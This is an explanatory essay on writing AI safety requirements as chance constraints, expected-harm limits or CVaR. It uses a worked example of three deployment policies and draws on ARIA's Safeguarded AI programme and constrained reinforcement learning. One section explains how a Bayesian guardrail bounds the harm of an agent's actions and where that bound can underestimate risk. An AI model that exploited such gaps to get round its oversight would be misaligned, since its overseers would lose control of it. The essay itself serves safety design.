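# Chance constraints, expected harm and conditional value-at-risk as ways to write a safety requirement

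## From a safety concern to a formula

A safety requirement for a system that acts under uncertainty is usually a limit on some measure of harm. People may want harm to be improbable, small on average, or bearable even in the worst cases. Each of these aims has a standard mathematical form. A chance constraint caps the probability of a harmful event. Expected harm is the probability-weighted average of harm over all cases. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average harm in a stated share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. When several parties have to agree on how one AI system will act, the choice of formula affects what they can agree on.

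### How a policy gives harm a distribution

A policy is a rule by which a system acts. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, point out that even a fixed model under a fixed policy behaves variably, because its surroundings are uncertain and its execution has random steps. A policy therefore determines a probability for each possible outcome. If the harm L is the number of people an outcome injures, then every policy gives L a probability distribution.

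Suppose an operator wants to run an AI system whose failures can injure the people who live nearby. Three policies are available:

| Policy | No injuries | 20 injuries | 200 injuries | Operator's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (default) | 88% | 10% | 2% | 0 |
| A | 90% | 10% | 0% | 1 |
| B | 98% | 0% | 2% | 3 |

The residents bear all the harm. D stays in force if the two sides don't agree. Policy A removes only the rare large accident, and B removes only the more frequent small one. The two sides can also agree on a lottery, which picks the policy to run at random. Choo and colleagues give the example of a service that routes 90% of its traffic to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a robust fallback. Harm also has a distribution under a lottery. For example, an even draw between A and B leads to 20 injuries with probability 5% and 200 with probability 1%.

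Some comparisons in the table need no formula. The chance of at least 20 injuries is 12% under D, 10% under A and 2% under B. The chance of 200 is 2% under both D and B, and zero under A. Neither A nor B makes any level of harm more likely than D does, so no reasonable measure can rate either as more dangerous than D. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) build this into their axioms for robotics in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*. One loss must count as at least as risky as another if it is at least as high whatever happens, and losses with equal distributions must count as equally risky.

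The axioms don't determine whether A or B is safer. A is more likely to injure at least 20 people, and B is more likely to injure 200. Somebody has to decide how to weigh a 10% chance of the small accident against a 2% chance of the large one, and choosing a formula for safety means making that kind of decision in advance.

### Numbers and verdicts

Majumdar and Pavone use the term risk metric for any rule that turns a random cost into one real number, which a designer can minimise or limit. They describe two extremes, the expected value and the worst case. The expected value does not reflect how the cost spreads around its average, and they doubt that a passenger would be content to hear that an autonomous car does not crash on average. The worst case does not account for probability, so a car whose only goal was never to crash would stay parked.

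Approval procedures mostly end in a yes or a no. Choo and colleagues describe the checks before a high-stakes deployment as gates, and failing any one of them stops the release. In their model, each stakeholder has a scalar measure and a minimum score, and accepts a proposal if its expected score reaches that minimum. The algorithm that searches for an agreement receives only the stakeholders' yes-or-no answers, not their scores.

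Turning a score into a verdict loses information. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a society should consent to, using each person's utility for every option and the minimum utility at which they approve. It keeps the utilities because a count of approvals cannot distinguish scattered, mild objections from those of a cohesive minority that ranks an option near the bottom. Residents who live next to the hazard could well be such a minority. A safety requirement therefore needs a number before it can give a verdict, and that number still matters afterwards.

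### World model, safety specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases a quantitative safety guarantee for an AI system on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and would supply harm distributions like those in the table. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

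In their formal definition, too, the specification first assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. The scale is bounded so that a system can satisfy the specification completely, which removes the pressure to optimise further. A probability already fits this scale, but someone would first have to divide an expected number of injuries by a maximum, which would be 200 in the example.

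The world model may return a set of distributions where the modellers cannot settle on one, so a real model might not give percentages as exact as those in the table. A safety certificate also depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for a model that has a small probability of being wrong at each step. If that probability is one in ten thousand, a proof of safety over 1,000 steps guarantees only about a 90% probability of safety.

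Harm also needs a definition. One proposed definition, intended as a starting point, is that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level of utility and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Counting injuries avoids the need to define harm in general, but leaves out every other kind of harm.

### What ARIA asks for

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis with which the programme began, wrote out a sample specification in symbols. With the logic put into words, it reads:

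E[someone comes to harm if the AI acts, and would not have if it did nothing] < 10⁻⁴

The bracket equals 1 when the statement in it is true and 0 when it is false, so it has the same value whether one person is injured or 200. The expectation E is taken over everything unknown about the world, so the left-hand side is the probability that the statement is true. The requirement is therefore a chance constraint with a tolerance of one in ten thousand.

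The table of distributions does not contain enough information to evaluate the comparison with doing nothing. If D is the result of doing nothing, A would harm nobody by this comparison as long as its accidents injured exactly the people whom D would have injured anyway. If they injured other people, the probability of harm would be 10%. A specification of this type needs a world model that tracks the same people through both courses of events.

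In May 2026 a new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, replaced the original one and moved the programme towards tools for mathematical modelling and formal verification, partly because AI had progressed faster than expected. Its sample specification, like the original's, is a cap on the probability of harm, measured against what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This is only an example and does not commit the programme to probability as the measure of harm.

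ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) call for proposals also asks for "quantitative bargaining solutions" for irreconcilable differences in goals, risk tolerances and preferences. A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one of the agreements open to the parties. Nash's rule, for example, chooses the one with the largest product of their gains. Ammann repeats this request and extends it to cases where information about the parties' attitudes to risk is incomplete. The ARIA call also mentions societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill.

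A bargaining rule works on numbers, and a risk tolerance is a limit on some quantity. A resident's limit of "at most 1%" means little until we know what the 1% measures. The choice of measure therefore comes before the bargaining and can favour one side.

### Three ways to weigh severity

An encoding is the formula that represents a stakeholder's concern. The three encodings differ in how the weight they give an accident depends on its severity.

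A chance constraint gives severity the shape of a step. It needs a severity threshold τ, the level of harm from which an outcome counts as a harm event, and a tolerance ε:

Pr(L ≥ τ) ≤ ε

Outcomes below τ have zero weight, and all outcomes at or above τ have the same weight. If τ is 20 injuries, the two accidents in the example count as equally bad, but raising τ to 21 excludes the small accident.

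Expected harm, E[L], is linear in both the severity of an accident and its probability. An accident with 200 injuries counts ten times as much as an equally likely one with 20, and a 2% chance of 200 injuries counts the same as a 20% chance of 20.

CVaR averages harm over the worst cases only, which for CVaR95 are the worst 5% by probability. Majumdar and Pavone describe CVaR as a measure of "how bad is bad". Within this tail, harm is weighted linearly, as in expected harm, and cases outside it get no weight. An accident's weight therefore depends on how it ranks among the other possible outcomes. Under A, the accident with 20 injuries fills the entire worst 5%. Under D, that accident is just as probable, but it fills only three of the five percentage points because the larger accident takes up the other two.

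### Limits and prices

Each of these measures can enter a decision as a constraint or as a penalty. Under a constraint, the decision-maker chooses the policy with the greatest benefit among those whose measured harm is at most some stated level. With a penalty, the decision-maker chooses the policy that maximizes benefit minus c times the measured harm, where the coefficient c is the amount of benefit that offsets one unit of measured harm.

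Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that penalties with a fixed coefficient are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. Part of their case is about accountability. Outsiders can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and they can see when someone relaxes it. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. In their example, a language model must produce no unsafe responses, but nobody records the trade-off when it ends up producing a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness.

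They also object on practical grounds that developers cannot tell from the coefficient what level of harm will result, and so have to search for a suitable value. In one experiment that they replicate, the aim was to remove half of a neural network's parameters, and the search took seven training runs.

Sometimes no penalty coefficient leads to the same choice as a limit. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which cos x is minimised for x between 0 and π/2, while sin x must stay within a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best permitted choice is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x instead. For every c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. For every c above 1, it is at x = 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. No value of c selects x = π/6. The same can happen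 with a short list of policies, where a compromise may be the best policy within the limit but lose to one extreme or the other at every coefficient.

The argument has acknowledged limits. In convex problems, where the trade-off curve has no dents, the right penalty coefficient does recover the constrained solution. A penalty may also be the better tool when a quantity is a soft preference or one objective among several. Bargaining does not clearly call for either a constraint or a penalty. Residents can insist on a limit, which rules out some policies before the talks begin, or accept a penalty, which concedes that a large enough benefit could outweigh their injuries.

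### All-or-nothing harm

The measures disagree much less when harm has only one possible size. Suppose an accident causes one unit of harm with probability p and none otherwise, and τ is one unit. The probability of a harm event is then p, and so is the expected harm, 1 × p.

CVaR95 is the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. If p is 1%, accidents make up a fifth of those cases and the average is 0.2. If p is 5% or more, all of those cases are accidents and the average is 1. In general, CVaR95 is the smaller of 1 and p/0.05. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves this for a classifier's errors, where each prediction is either right or wrong, and *It begins with a boundary* (2023) derives the same formula for any yes-or-no event.

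A limit on one measure is then equivalent to a limit on the others. Requiring p ≤ 1% is the same as requiring an expected harm of at most 0.01, or a CVaR95 of at most 0.2. The equivalence fails only where CVaR95 has reached its maximum of 1. A policy with a 6% chance of an accident and one with a 60% chance both have a CVaR95 of 1, although the second is ten times as likely to do harm. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) shows that whatever minimises the probability of error also minimises CVaR, but if every available option is bad enough to reach the maximum, they are all equally good as measured by CVaR.

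Apart from that ceiling, when all accidents are the same size, parties can disagree about how much risk to accept, but the choice of formula gives them no further reason to disagree. If the accidents under policies A and B were equally large, all three measures would favour B, the operator's preferred policy, because its accident is five times less likely. The measures can rank A and B differently only because B's accident injures ten times as many people.

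## Limiting the probability of harm

Whoever writes a chance constraint, Pr(L ≥ τ) ≤ ε, has to choose the threshold τ, the tolerance ε, which hazards the limit covers together, and whether to calculate the probability before or after new information arrives. Each choice can change which policies satisfy the constraint.

### Origins

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper set out the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). It grew out of work for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to plan the production, storage and distribution of heating oil when demand depended on the weather. In *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall that the first model treated the weather as an opponent in a game that knew the company's plans and wanted to upset them. The company aimed to meet all demand, but demand had exceeded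 what it could supply several times. The new model replaced the opponent with a probability distribution and required the company to meet demand almost all of the time instead of always.

In the general form, a planner chooses the decision rule with the lowest expected cost among those that satisfy some condition with at least a stated probability, such as 95%. A decision rule specifies what to do for each possible observation.

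The Stanford lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* give an example with a portfolio of ten assets. Without a limit on risk, the best portfolio has an expected return of 10.66% and loses money with probability 20.3%. With the probability of a loss limited to 5%, the best portfolio has an expected return of 7.51% and loses money with probability 5.0%. The optimiser uses the whole tolerance because a safer portfolio would earn less. Residents who agree to a tolerance of 5% should therefore expect a system that maximises the operator's benefit to run close to 5% whenever risk is profitable.

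According to the slides, a confidence level of 99.9%, which is a tolerance of one in a thousand, is meaningless unless the modeller is sure about the tails of the distribution. ARIA's sample specification sets a tolerance of one in ten thousand, which is ten times stricter.

### The same limit as a value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) instead starts from a probability and gives a level of harm. The VaR at 95%, or VaR95, is the smallest number v for which Pr(L ≤ v) is at least 95%, so the harm L exceeds v with a probability of at most 5%.

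Suppose that τ is 10 injuries and ε is 5%. Three steps show that the chance constraint is a limit on VaR95:

1. Injuries come in whole numbers, so "at least 10" means "more than 9". The constraint Pr(L ≥ 10) ≤ 5% is the same as Pr(L ≤ 9) ≥ 95%.
2. If this holds, then 9 is one of the numbers v that satisfy the definition of VaR95. The smallest such number is therefore at most 9.
3. Conversely, if VaR95 is at most 9, then Pr(L ≤ 9) is at least as large as Pr(L ≤ VaR95), which is at least 95% by definition.

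The requirement is therefore VaR95 ≤ 9. Policy B has a 98% probability of no injuries, so its VaR95 is 0 and it passes. For policies D and A, that probability is only 88% and 90%, both below the required 95%. The next possible number of injuries is 20, so both have a VaR95 of 20 and fail.

The same policies satisfy both forms, but the two forms yield different numbers. Policy D has a 12% chance of at least 10 injuries and policy A has a 10% chance, yet their VaR95 is equal. A negotiator who saw only the VaR would not know that A is an improvement on D. VaR is also non-convex in general, which makes it harder to optimise under chance constraints.

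### Choosing the threshold

The order of A and B depends on where the threshold lies:

| Policy | Probability of at least 10 injuries | Probability of at least 100 injuries |
|---|---|---|
| D | 12% | 2% |
| A | 10% | 0% |
| B | 2% | 2% |

B counts as the safer policy when τ is 10, and A does when τ is 100. The order changes as soon as τ rises above 20.

The outcome also depends on the tolerance ε. If the threshold τ is 10 and ε is 5%, only B passes, and B is also the operator's favourite. If τ is 100 and ε is 5%, all three policies pass and the operator would again choose B. The residents get A only if they set τ at 100 and ε at 1%. If they set τ at 10 and ε at 1%, none of the three policies passes, and neither does D, the policy that stays in force if the talks break down.

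Residents who fear both accidents might ask for at most a 5% chance of 10 or more injuries and at most a 1% chance of 100 or more. Neither A nor B meets both limits, so the parties might try a lottery between them. The probability of a harm event under a lottery is the weighted average of the probabilities under its policies. The lottery meets the 5% limit only if it selects A at most 37.5% of the time, and the 1% limit only if it selects A at least half of the time, so no lottery between A and B meets both. Including D doesn't help, because D is at least as likely as B to cause either kind of event. Each limit is reasonable by itself, and the parties might not notice the conflict until they do the arithmetic.

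### Individual and joint limits

A system can usually cause harm in more than one way. Charnes and colleagues distinguish individual chance constraints, which limit the probability of each failure separately, from joint ones, which limit the probability that at least one failure occurs.

Suppose two independent hazards each have a 4% chance of causing harm. Both pass an individual limit of 5%. The chance that neither causes harm is 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%, so the chance that at least one does is 7.84%, and the system fails a joint limit of 5%.

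If two hazards each have a 4% probability, the probability that at least one occurs depends on how they are related. It is 4% if they always occur together and 8% if they never do. A designer who doesn't know the relation can keep this probability to at most 5% by limiting each hazard to 2.5%, but these limits are stricter than necessary if the hazards sometimes occur together.

Repeated actions raise the same problem. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, calculate that if an agent takes 25 actions in a row, each with a 10% chance of harm, the chance of harm overall is about 93%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each action could have only about a 0.2% chance of harm. An AI agent may take many more than 25 actions, so a limit on the risk per action means little unless the number of actions is also known.

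Individual and joint limits may also suit different people. If the two hazards threaten different streets, the residents of each street face a 4% risk and might be content with an individual limit. A town council responsible for both streets would have a reason to ask for a joint limit.

### Arguments for limiting probability

A chance constraint needs no severity scale, which is an advantage where people cannot agree on how to compare injuries. The parties have to agree on which outcomes are harm events, but not on whether 200 injuries are exactly ten times as bad as 20. If they measured harm by the square of the number of injuries, and squared τ too, every probability would stay the same, whereas the same change of scale can alter which of two policies has the lower average harm. The parties still have to make a judgement about severity when they choose the threshold, because whether A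 or B counts as safer depends on whether the threshold is 10 or 100.

Limits on probability also resemble rules that people recognise as rights. Some moral philosophers hold that each person has a right not to face more than a certain risk of harm from others. The threshold is above zero because a ban on all risk would forbid ordinary activities such as making toast, which carries a tiny risk of killing a neighbour. A resident who claims such a right can state it as a chance constraint, and no benefit to the operator outweighs it.

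However, a right of this kind belongs to an individual, while L counts injuries among all the residents. Suppose 1,000 people live near the system, all equally exposed. Under A, a 10% chance of an accident that injures 20 of them gives each resident a 0.2% chance of injury. Under B, each resident's chance is 0.4%. A limit on each resident's own risk therefore favours A, while a limit on the chance of at least 10 injuries favours B. Residents who think of safety as a right should check which limit their agreement uses.

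One objection to the philosophical idea is that someone who plays Russian roulette on a stranger seems to wrong the stranger even if the gun has enough chambers to put the risk below the threshold. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised another objection in 2006. As with individual and joint limits, two acts may each carry a risk below the moral threshold while their combined risk exceeds it, so a theory can permit each act and forbid the pair.

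A limit on probability suits verifiers that produce bounds on probability. A verifier can rarely determine the exact chance of harm, but if it can show that the chance is at most 3%, the system meets a limit of 5%. Bengio and colleagues have worked out how an AI system could calculate such a bound while running.

### A cautious bound on harm from an AI's actions

In one design, a guardrail checks each action that an AI agent proposes. Harm is a binary variable H, which is 1 if the action violates the safety specification and 0 if it doesn't. The guardrail rejects the action if its estimate of the probability that H = 1 is above a limit C. This probability is hard to estimate because several theories of how the world works may fit the data, and they can imply very different probabilities of harm.

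Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' estimates is risky because the member who is right may be in a minority. The most pessimistic estimate is a safe bound, but using it could let one far-fetched theory block almost everything. Their solution considers both how pessimistic a theory is and how plausible it is, as measured by its posterior, the probability that it is true given the data so far.

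Suppose three theories have posteriors of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the chance of harm from an action is 1% under the first, 2% under the second and 20% under the third. The weighted average is 3.2%, which would pass a limit of 5%. The cautious method multiplies each theory's posterior by its chance of harm, which gives 0.6%, 0.6% and 2%. It then selects the theory with the largest product, here the third, and uses that theory's estimate of 20%, which exceeds the limit, so the guardrail rejects the action.

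A theorem shows that, after enough data, the selected estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its observations are seldom independent draws. A second bound covers this case. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at every step with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In the example, an α of 0.05 keeps all three theories and the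 bound is 20%. Raising α to 0.2 drops the third theory and lowers the bound to 2%.

The probabilistic guarantee that the bound is correct covers all steps jointly, but C limits the probability of harm for each action separately. Even a perfect guardrail could therefore let risk accumulate over a long sequence of actions.

The researchers simulated a game of up to 25 rounds in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain rewards. A reward above a set threshold counted as harm and ended the game, so safety conflicted with seeking high rewards. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with access to the true theory prevented nearly all harm when C was small enough, but harm was common when C was 10%.

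Results for the second bound depended heavily on α. The guardrail rejected almost all actions when α was close to 0, and the agent earned little, but it rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, and harm was frequent. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the bound usually underestimated that probability when α was large.

The argument from verification therefore holds only in part. The bound has the right form for a chance constraint, but it depends on the true theory being on the list, which nobody can check outside a simulated game. In 2024 the researchers said the open problems still included excessive caution, the amount of computation needed for posteriors, and the translation of harm from ordinary language.

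### When information has a negative value

Free information should not make a decision-maker worse off on average, since they can ignore it. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which a chance constraint makes the expected value of partial information negative and that of perfect information even lower.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a site needs protection, which costs 10 and always works. If the site needs protection and doesn't have it, harm occurs. The safety requirement allows a probability of harm of up to 5%. An operator with no further information may leave the site unprotected, because the probability of harm is then exactly 5%.

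Now suppose a perfect test shows whether the site needs protection, and the limit applies to the probability of harm given the result. In 95% of cases the operator learns that there is no danger and pays nothing. In the other 5%, harm would be certain without protection, so the operator has to spend 10. The expected cost rises from 0 to 0.5, so the information is worth −0.5 to the operator.

Other tests have different effects:

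| Information | Chance that the operator must protect | Expected cost | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 5% |
| Test that finds 60% of dangerous cases, no false alarms | 3% | 0.3 | 2% |
| Perfect test | 5% | 0.5 | 0% |
| Test that moves the probability to 5.1% or 4.9%, with equal chances | 50% | 5 | 2.45% |

The first three rows reproduce Blau's ordering. The result is less alarming than it sounds because the information makes the site safer, although it costs the operator money. Its value is negative only because the operator's costs don't include harm. The result in the last row is harder to defend, since a test that provides almost no information costs ten times as much as a perfect one and prevents about half as much harm. This happens because a tiny change in the estimate is enough to cross the limit.

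Blau's example started an argument in the journal *Management Science* that lasted more than a decade. In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Charnes and Cooper (1975) complained that Blau had hinted at wider philosophical objections without developing them.

Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) criticised chance constraints more broadly in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*. They compared them with recourse models, in which the planner can correct a shortfall afterwards by incurring a penalty, and judged chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". They also found little evidence that people who applied it took the necessary care. Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, answered that the critics had condemned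 a whole method because of one artificial example, which they had also analysed wrongly.

Another defence was to translate the constrained problem into one of maximising expected utility, where information keeps its normal value. Jagannathan did this in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985). In a 1987 reply, LaValle objected that the translated problem was not equivalent to the original, so Blau's example still stood. Jagannathan's *Response* (1987) gave a counterexample to a result LaValle had relied on. Nau reviewed the exchange in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how difficult it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

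### Before or after the signal

The negative value disappears if the limit applies before the signal arrives. Charnes and colleagues distinguished two versions of the constraint two years before Blau's article. A conditional constraint limits the probability of harm given what the decision-maker has observed, while a total constraint limits that probability averaged over everything the decision-maker might observe.

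Under a total constraint of 5%, the operator in the example can take the perfect test and still do nothing, because the overall probability of harm remains 5%. The information then has a value of zero. Its value can never be negative under this constraint, because the operator can always ignore the signal. If the chance that the site needs protection were 8%, a perfect test would reduce the average cost from 10 to 0.8, because the operator could protect the site only when necessary instead of every time.

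The drawback is that an operator who learns that harm is certain may still let it happen, on the grounds that operators learn this only 5% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with a right against risk. Residents who know they are about to be injured will not accept the excuse that the average probability of harm was within the limit. A conditional constraint protects them in that situation, but it gives the operator a reason to avoid learning whether harm is likely.

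Bengio and colleagues propose a conditional guardrail, which assesses each action given everything observed so far. A developer who needs such a guardrail's approval could have the same reason to avoid a revealing test.

Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, calculate how strong the motive to avoid information can be. In their example, a manager would lose three times the cost of a repair if an asset failed, and so would choose to repair it only if the probability of failure were above one third. A regulation requires repair once the probability reaches 10%. If the current estimate is just below 10%, the manager would pay up to 14% of the repair cost to avoid a free inspection, and up to 35% to avoid one that reveals almost nothing. If the estimate is just above 10%, the manager would pay far too much for an inspection,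 because the result might remove the duty to repair. They also cite a real environmental clean-up project that took few field samples, to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success.

Regulators can require inspections, but Pozzi and colleagues also propose changing what the manager pays. In their example, society values a failure at ten times the cost of a repair. A penalty for failure of about four times the repair cost and a 30% repair subsidy would lead the manager to repair once the probability of failure reaches 10%, without being ordered to. The limit on probability would then be redundant, because the manager's expected costs already include the penalty for failure.

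## Limiting or penalising expected harm

A chance constraint ignores how far an accident exceeds the threshold, whereas expected harm takes its full size into account:

E[L] = Σ (probability of an outcome × harm in that outcome)

| Policy | From the small accident | From the large accident | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10% × 20 = 2 | 2% × 200 = 4 | 6 injuries |
| A | 10% × 20 = 2 | 0 | 2 injuries |
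| B | 0 | 2% × 200 = 4 | 4 injuries |

A has a lower expected harm than B, but B is less likely to cause at least 10 injuries. If the residents limit expected harm to 5, both policies meet the limit and the operator chooses B. If they limit it to 3, A is the only single policy that meets the limit. However, choosing between A and B by a fair coin flip has an expected harm of exactly 3 and gives the operator an average benefit of 2, twice that of A alone.

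With a penalty of c per expected injury, A scores 1 − 2c, B scores 3 − 4c and D scores −6c. B scores highest if c is below 1, and A scores highest if c is above 1. At c = 1, every lottery between A and B scores −1, so no value of c makes the even draw, which is best under a limit of 3 expected injuries, score higher than every other option.

### Adding up over time, hazards and people

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the quantities are related. If two hazards each have a 4% chance of injuring 20 people, the expected harm is 0.8 injuries from each and 1.6 in total, however often the two coincide.

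The same rule applies over time. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of harm, causes 2.5 harmful events on average. A limit of 0.05 expected harmful events in total allows each action a 0.2% chance of harm, about the same as a 5% limit on the probability of any harm would allow. The two limits are nearly the same when harm is rare, because two harmful events then seldom happen in the same run.

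Expected harm is also the sum of the risks to individuals, so if all residents are equally exposed, it ranks policies in the same order as each resident's own risk. But an expected harm of four injuries could mean that four particular people are certain to be injured, so a limit on the total doesn't protect any given person.

The penalty form also avoids Blau's problem with information. Suppose the operator of the site with a 5% chance of needing protection, at a cost of 10, pays a penalty of 100 if harm occurs. Without a test, it is cheaper to leave the site unprotected, at an expected cost of 5. A perfect test reduces the expected cost to 0.5, so under the penalty the test is worth 4.5 to the operator instead of −0.5.

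### A budget for harm

Additivity is especially useful in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step t, the system is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. The state and action determine the reward r(sₜ, aₜ) and the probabilities of the next state.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a harm h(sₜ, aₜ) to each step and a budget d for the expected total. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. The problem is to find the policy that will

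maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ h(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. If γ is 0.99, an injury 100 steps from now uses only 37% as much of the budget as an injury today. Residents might accept discounting the operator's profits but not their own injuries. Profit and harm can have different discount factors, and the one for harm can be set to 1 if the process has a fixed length.

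Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) say in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limits on expected harm are popular because harm has the same mathematical form as reward. If both have the same discount factor, an algorithm can subtract c times the harm from the reward at each step and then solve an ordinary Markov decision process. Many algorithms adjust c as they learn, raising it when expected harm is over budget and lowering it when expected harm is under budget, so the developer only has to choose the budget.

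The best policy may need to choose some actions at random, just as the even draw between A and B was the best choice under a limit of 3. The budget also applies only to the average over many runs. Policy B exactly meets a budget of 4 injuries, even though 98% of its runs cause no injuries and the other 2% cause 50 times the budgeted number.

### Turning a probability into an expected cost

Wachi and colleagues compare seven ways to write a safety constraint. Three of them require that violations have zero probability. If any injury counts as a violation, none of the policies in the example could meet that requirement. Such requirements usually make a system safer but reduce its reward.

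The other four limit an expected value or a probability. The probability that a system ever enters an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps it spends in unsafe states. A limit of 0.05 on the expected number of steps therefore guarantees a probability of at most 5%, but it can be stricter than that guarantee requires. If a robot has a 2% chance of entering an unsafe area and always stays there for ten steps, the expected number is 0.2 and the robot fails the limit.

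The two quantities become equal if the model counts only the first entry. Suppose that entering an unsafe state leads to an absorbing failure state, which the system can never leave. The cost is 1 on entry and 0 at every other step, without discounting. The total cost N is then 1 if the system ever fails and 0 if it doesn't, so

E[N] = 1 × Pr(failure) + 0 × Pr(no failure) = Pr(failure)

A chance constraint with tolerance ε is therefore the same as a limit of ε on this expected cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure at step 100 would add only 0.37 to the total, so a system could meet the limit by failing late. If the real system would continue after a failure, the model can instead record whether one has happened and count only the first.

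How a requirement on expected cost treats severity therefore depends on what the cost measures. Policy B has an expected cost of 0.02 if the cost is the number of accidents and 4 if it is the number of injuries. Residents offered a limit on expected cost should ask what the cost measures.

### The argument from rational choice

The best-known argument for averaging comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It starts from four premises about a person who has to choose between lotteries:

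1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or considers them equally good.
2. Transitivity: someone who prefers P to Q and Q to R also prefers P to R.
3. Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some lottery between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
4. Independence: someone who prefers P to Q also prefers a lottery that gives P with some probability, and R otherwise, to one that gives Q with the same probability and R otherwise.

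Under the theorem, anyone who satisfies all four premises chooses as if they gave each outcome a number and maximised the expected value of that number. When the outcomes are harms, this means minimising expected severity on some scale.

For a resident who cares only about injuries, continuity implies that some chance of 200 injuries is exactly as bad as 20 injuries for certain. If that chance is 10%, then by independence she can replace the small accident under A with a 10% chance of the large one. The small accident has a probability of 10%, so A is as bad as a 1% chance of 200 injuries. B has a 2% chance of 200 injuries, so she prefers A. If 20 certain injuries were instead as bad for her as a 30% chance of 200, A would be as bad as a 3% chance of 200 injuries and she would prefer B. Her preference changes at 20%, where the large accident is five times as bad as the small one.

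Concluding that severity is proportional to the number of injuries requires a premise beyond the theorem, such as that each additional injury is equally bad however many other people are hurt. There is a moral case for this premise, since an injured person's pain doesn't depend on the size of the accident.

The premises are also open to dispute. Residents may be unable to compare some outcomes, which would violate completeness. Independence is the most controversial premise, because many people give extra weight to certainty. Maurice Allais raised this objection in 1953 using pairs of choices where common and apparently sensible answers violate independence. Defenders of expected utility can reply that these answers are mistakes, but a bargaining process has to work with the preferences people actually have.

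The argument also supports penalties better than limits. Suppose someone wants the greatest benefit with an expected harm of at most 3. Policy A has an expected harm of 2 and a benefit of 1, while policy B has an expected harm of 4 and a benefit of 3. This person prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now combine each policy with a 50% chance of shutting the system down, which causes no harm and brings no benefit. This halves the figures for both policies, so both lotteries are within the limit and the person prefers the one with B for its greater benefit. This reversal violates independence, and it can't happen under a penalty.

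### Disasters and the severity scale

To calculate expected harm, someone has to put all harms on one scale, deciding how many broken fingers are as bad as one lost leg and how either compares with a flooded house. But a rough scale is sometimes enough. A is safer than B if the large accident is more than five times as bad as the small one, so residents who agree on that don't have to settle the exact ratio.

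A more basic objection, which many people share, is that a 2% chance of 200 injuries has the same expected harm as 4 certain injuries, although a community might recover from 4 injuries and be overwhelmed by 200. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, made a similar point about robots. Of two policies with the same average cost, the one whose costs are more spread out is more likely to exceed a level at which the robot fails. A limit on the average can't distinguish the two policies, so Kim and Oh limited CVaR instead.

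A defender of expected utility can answer the objection by using a convex scale, on which each additional injury adds more severity than the one before. If severity is the square of the number of injuries, 4 injuries for certain count as 16, while a 2% chance of 200 counts as 0.02 × 40,000 = 800. The average is still linear in the probabilities, so the four premises still hold. On this scale D scores 840, A scores 40 and B scores 800.

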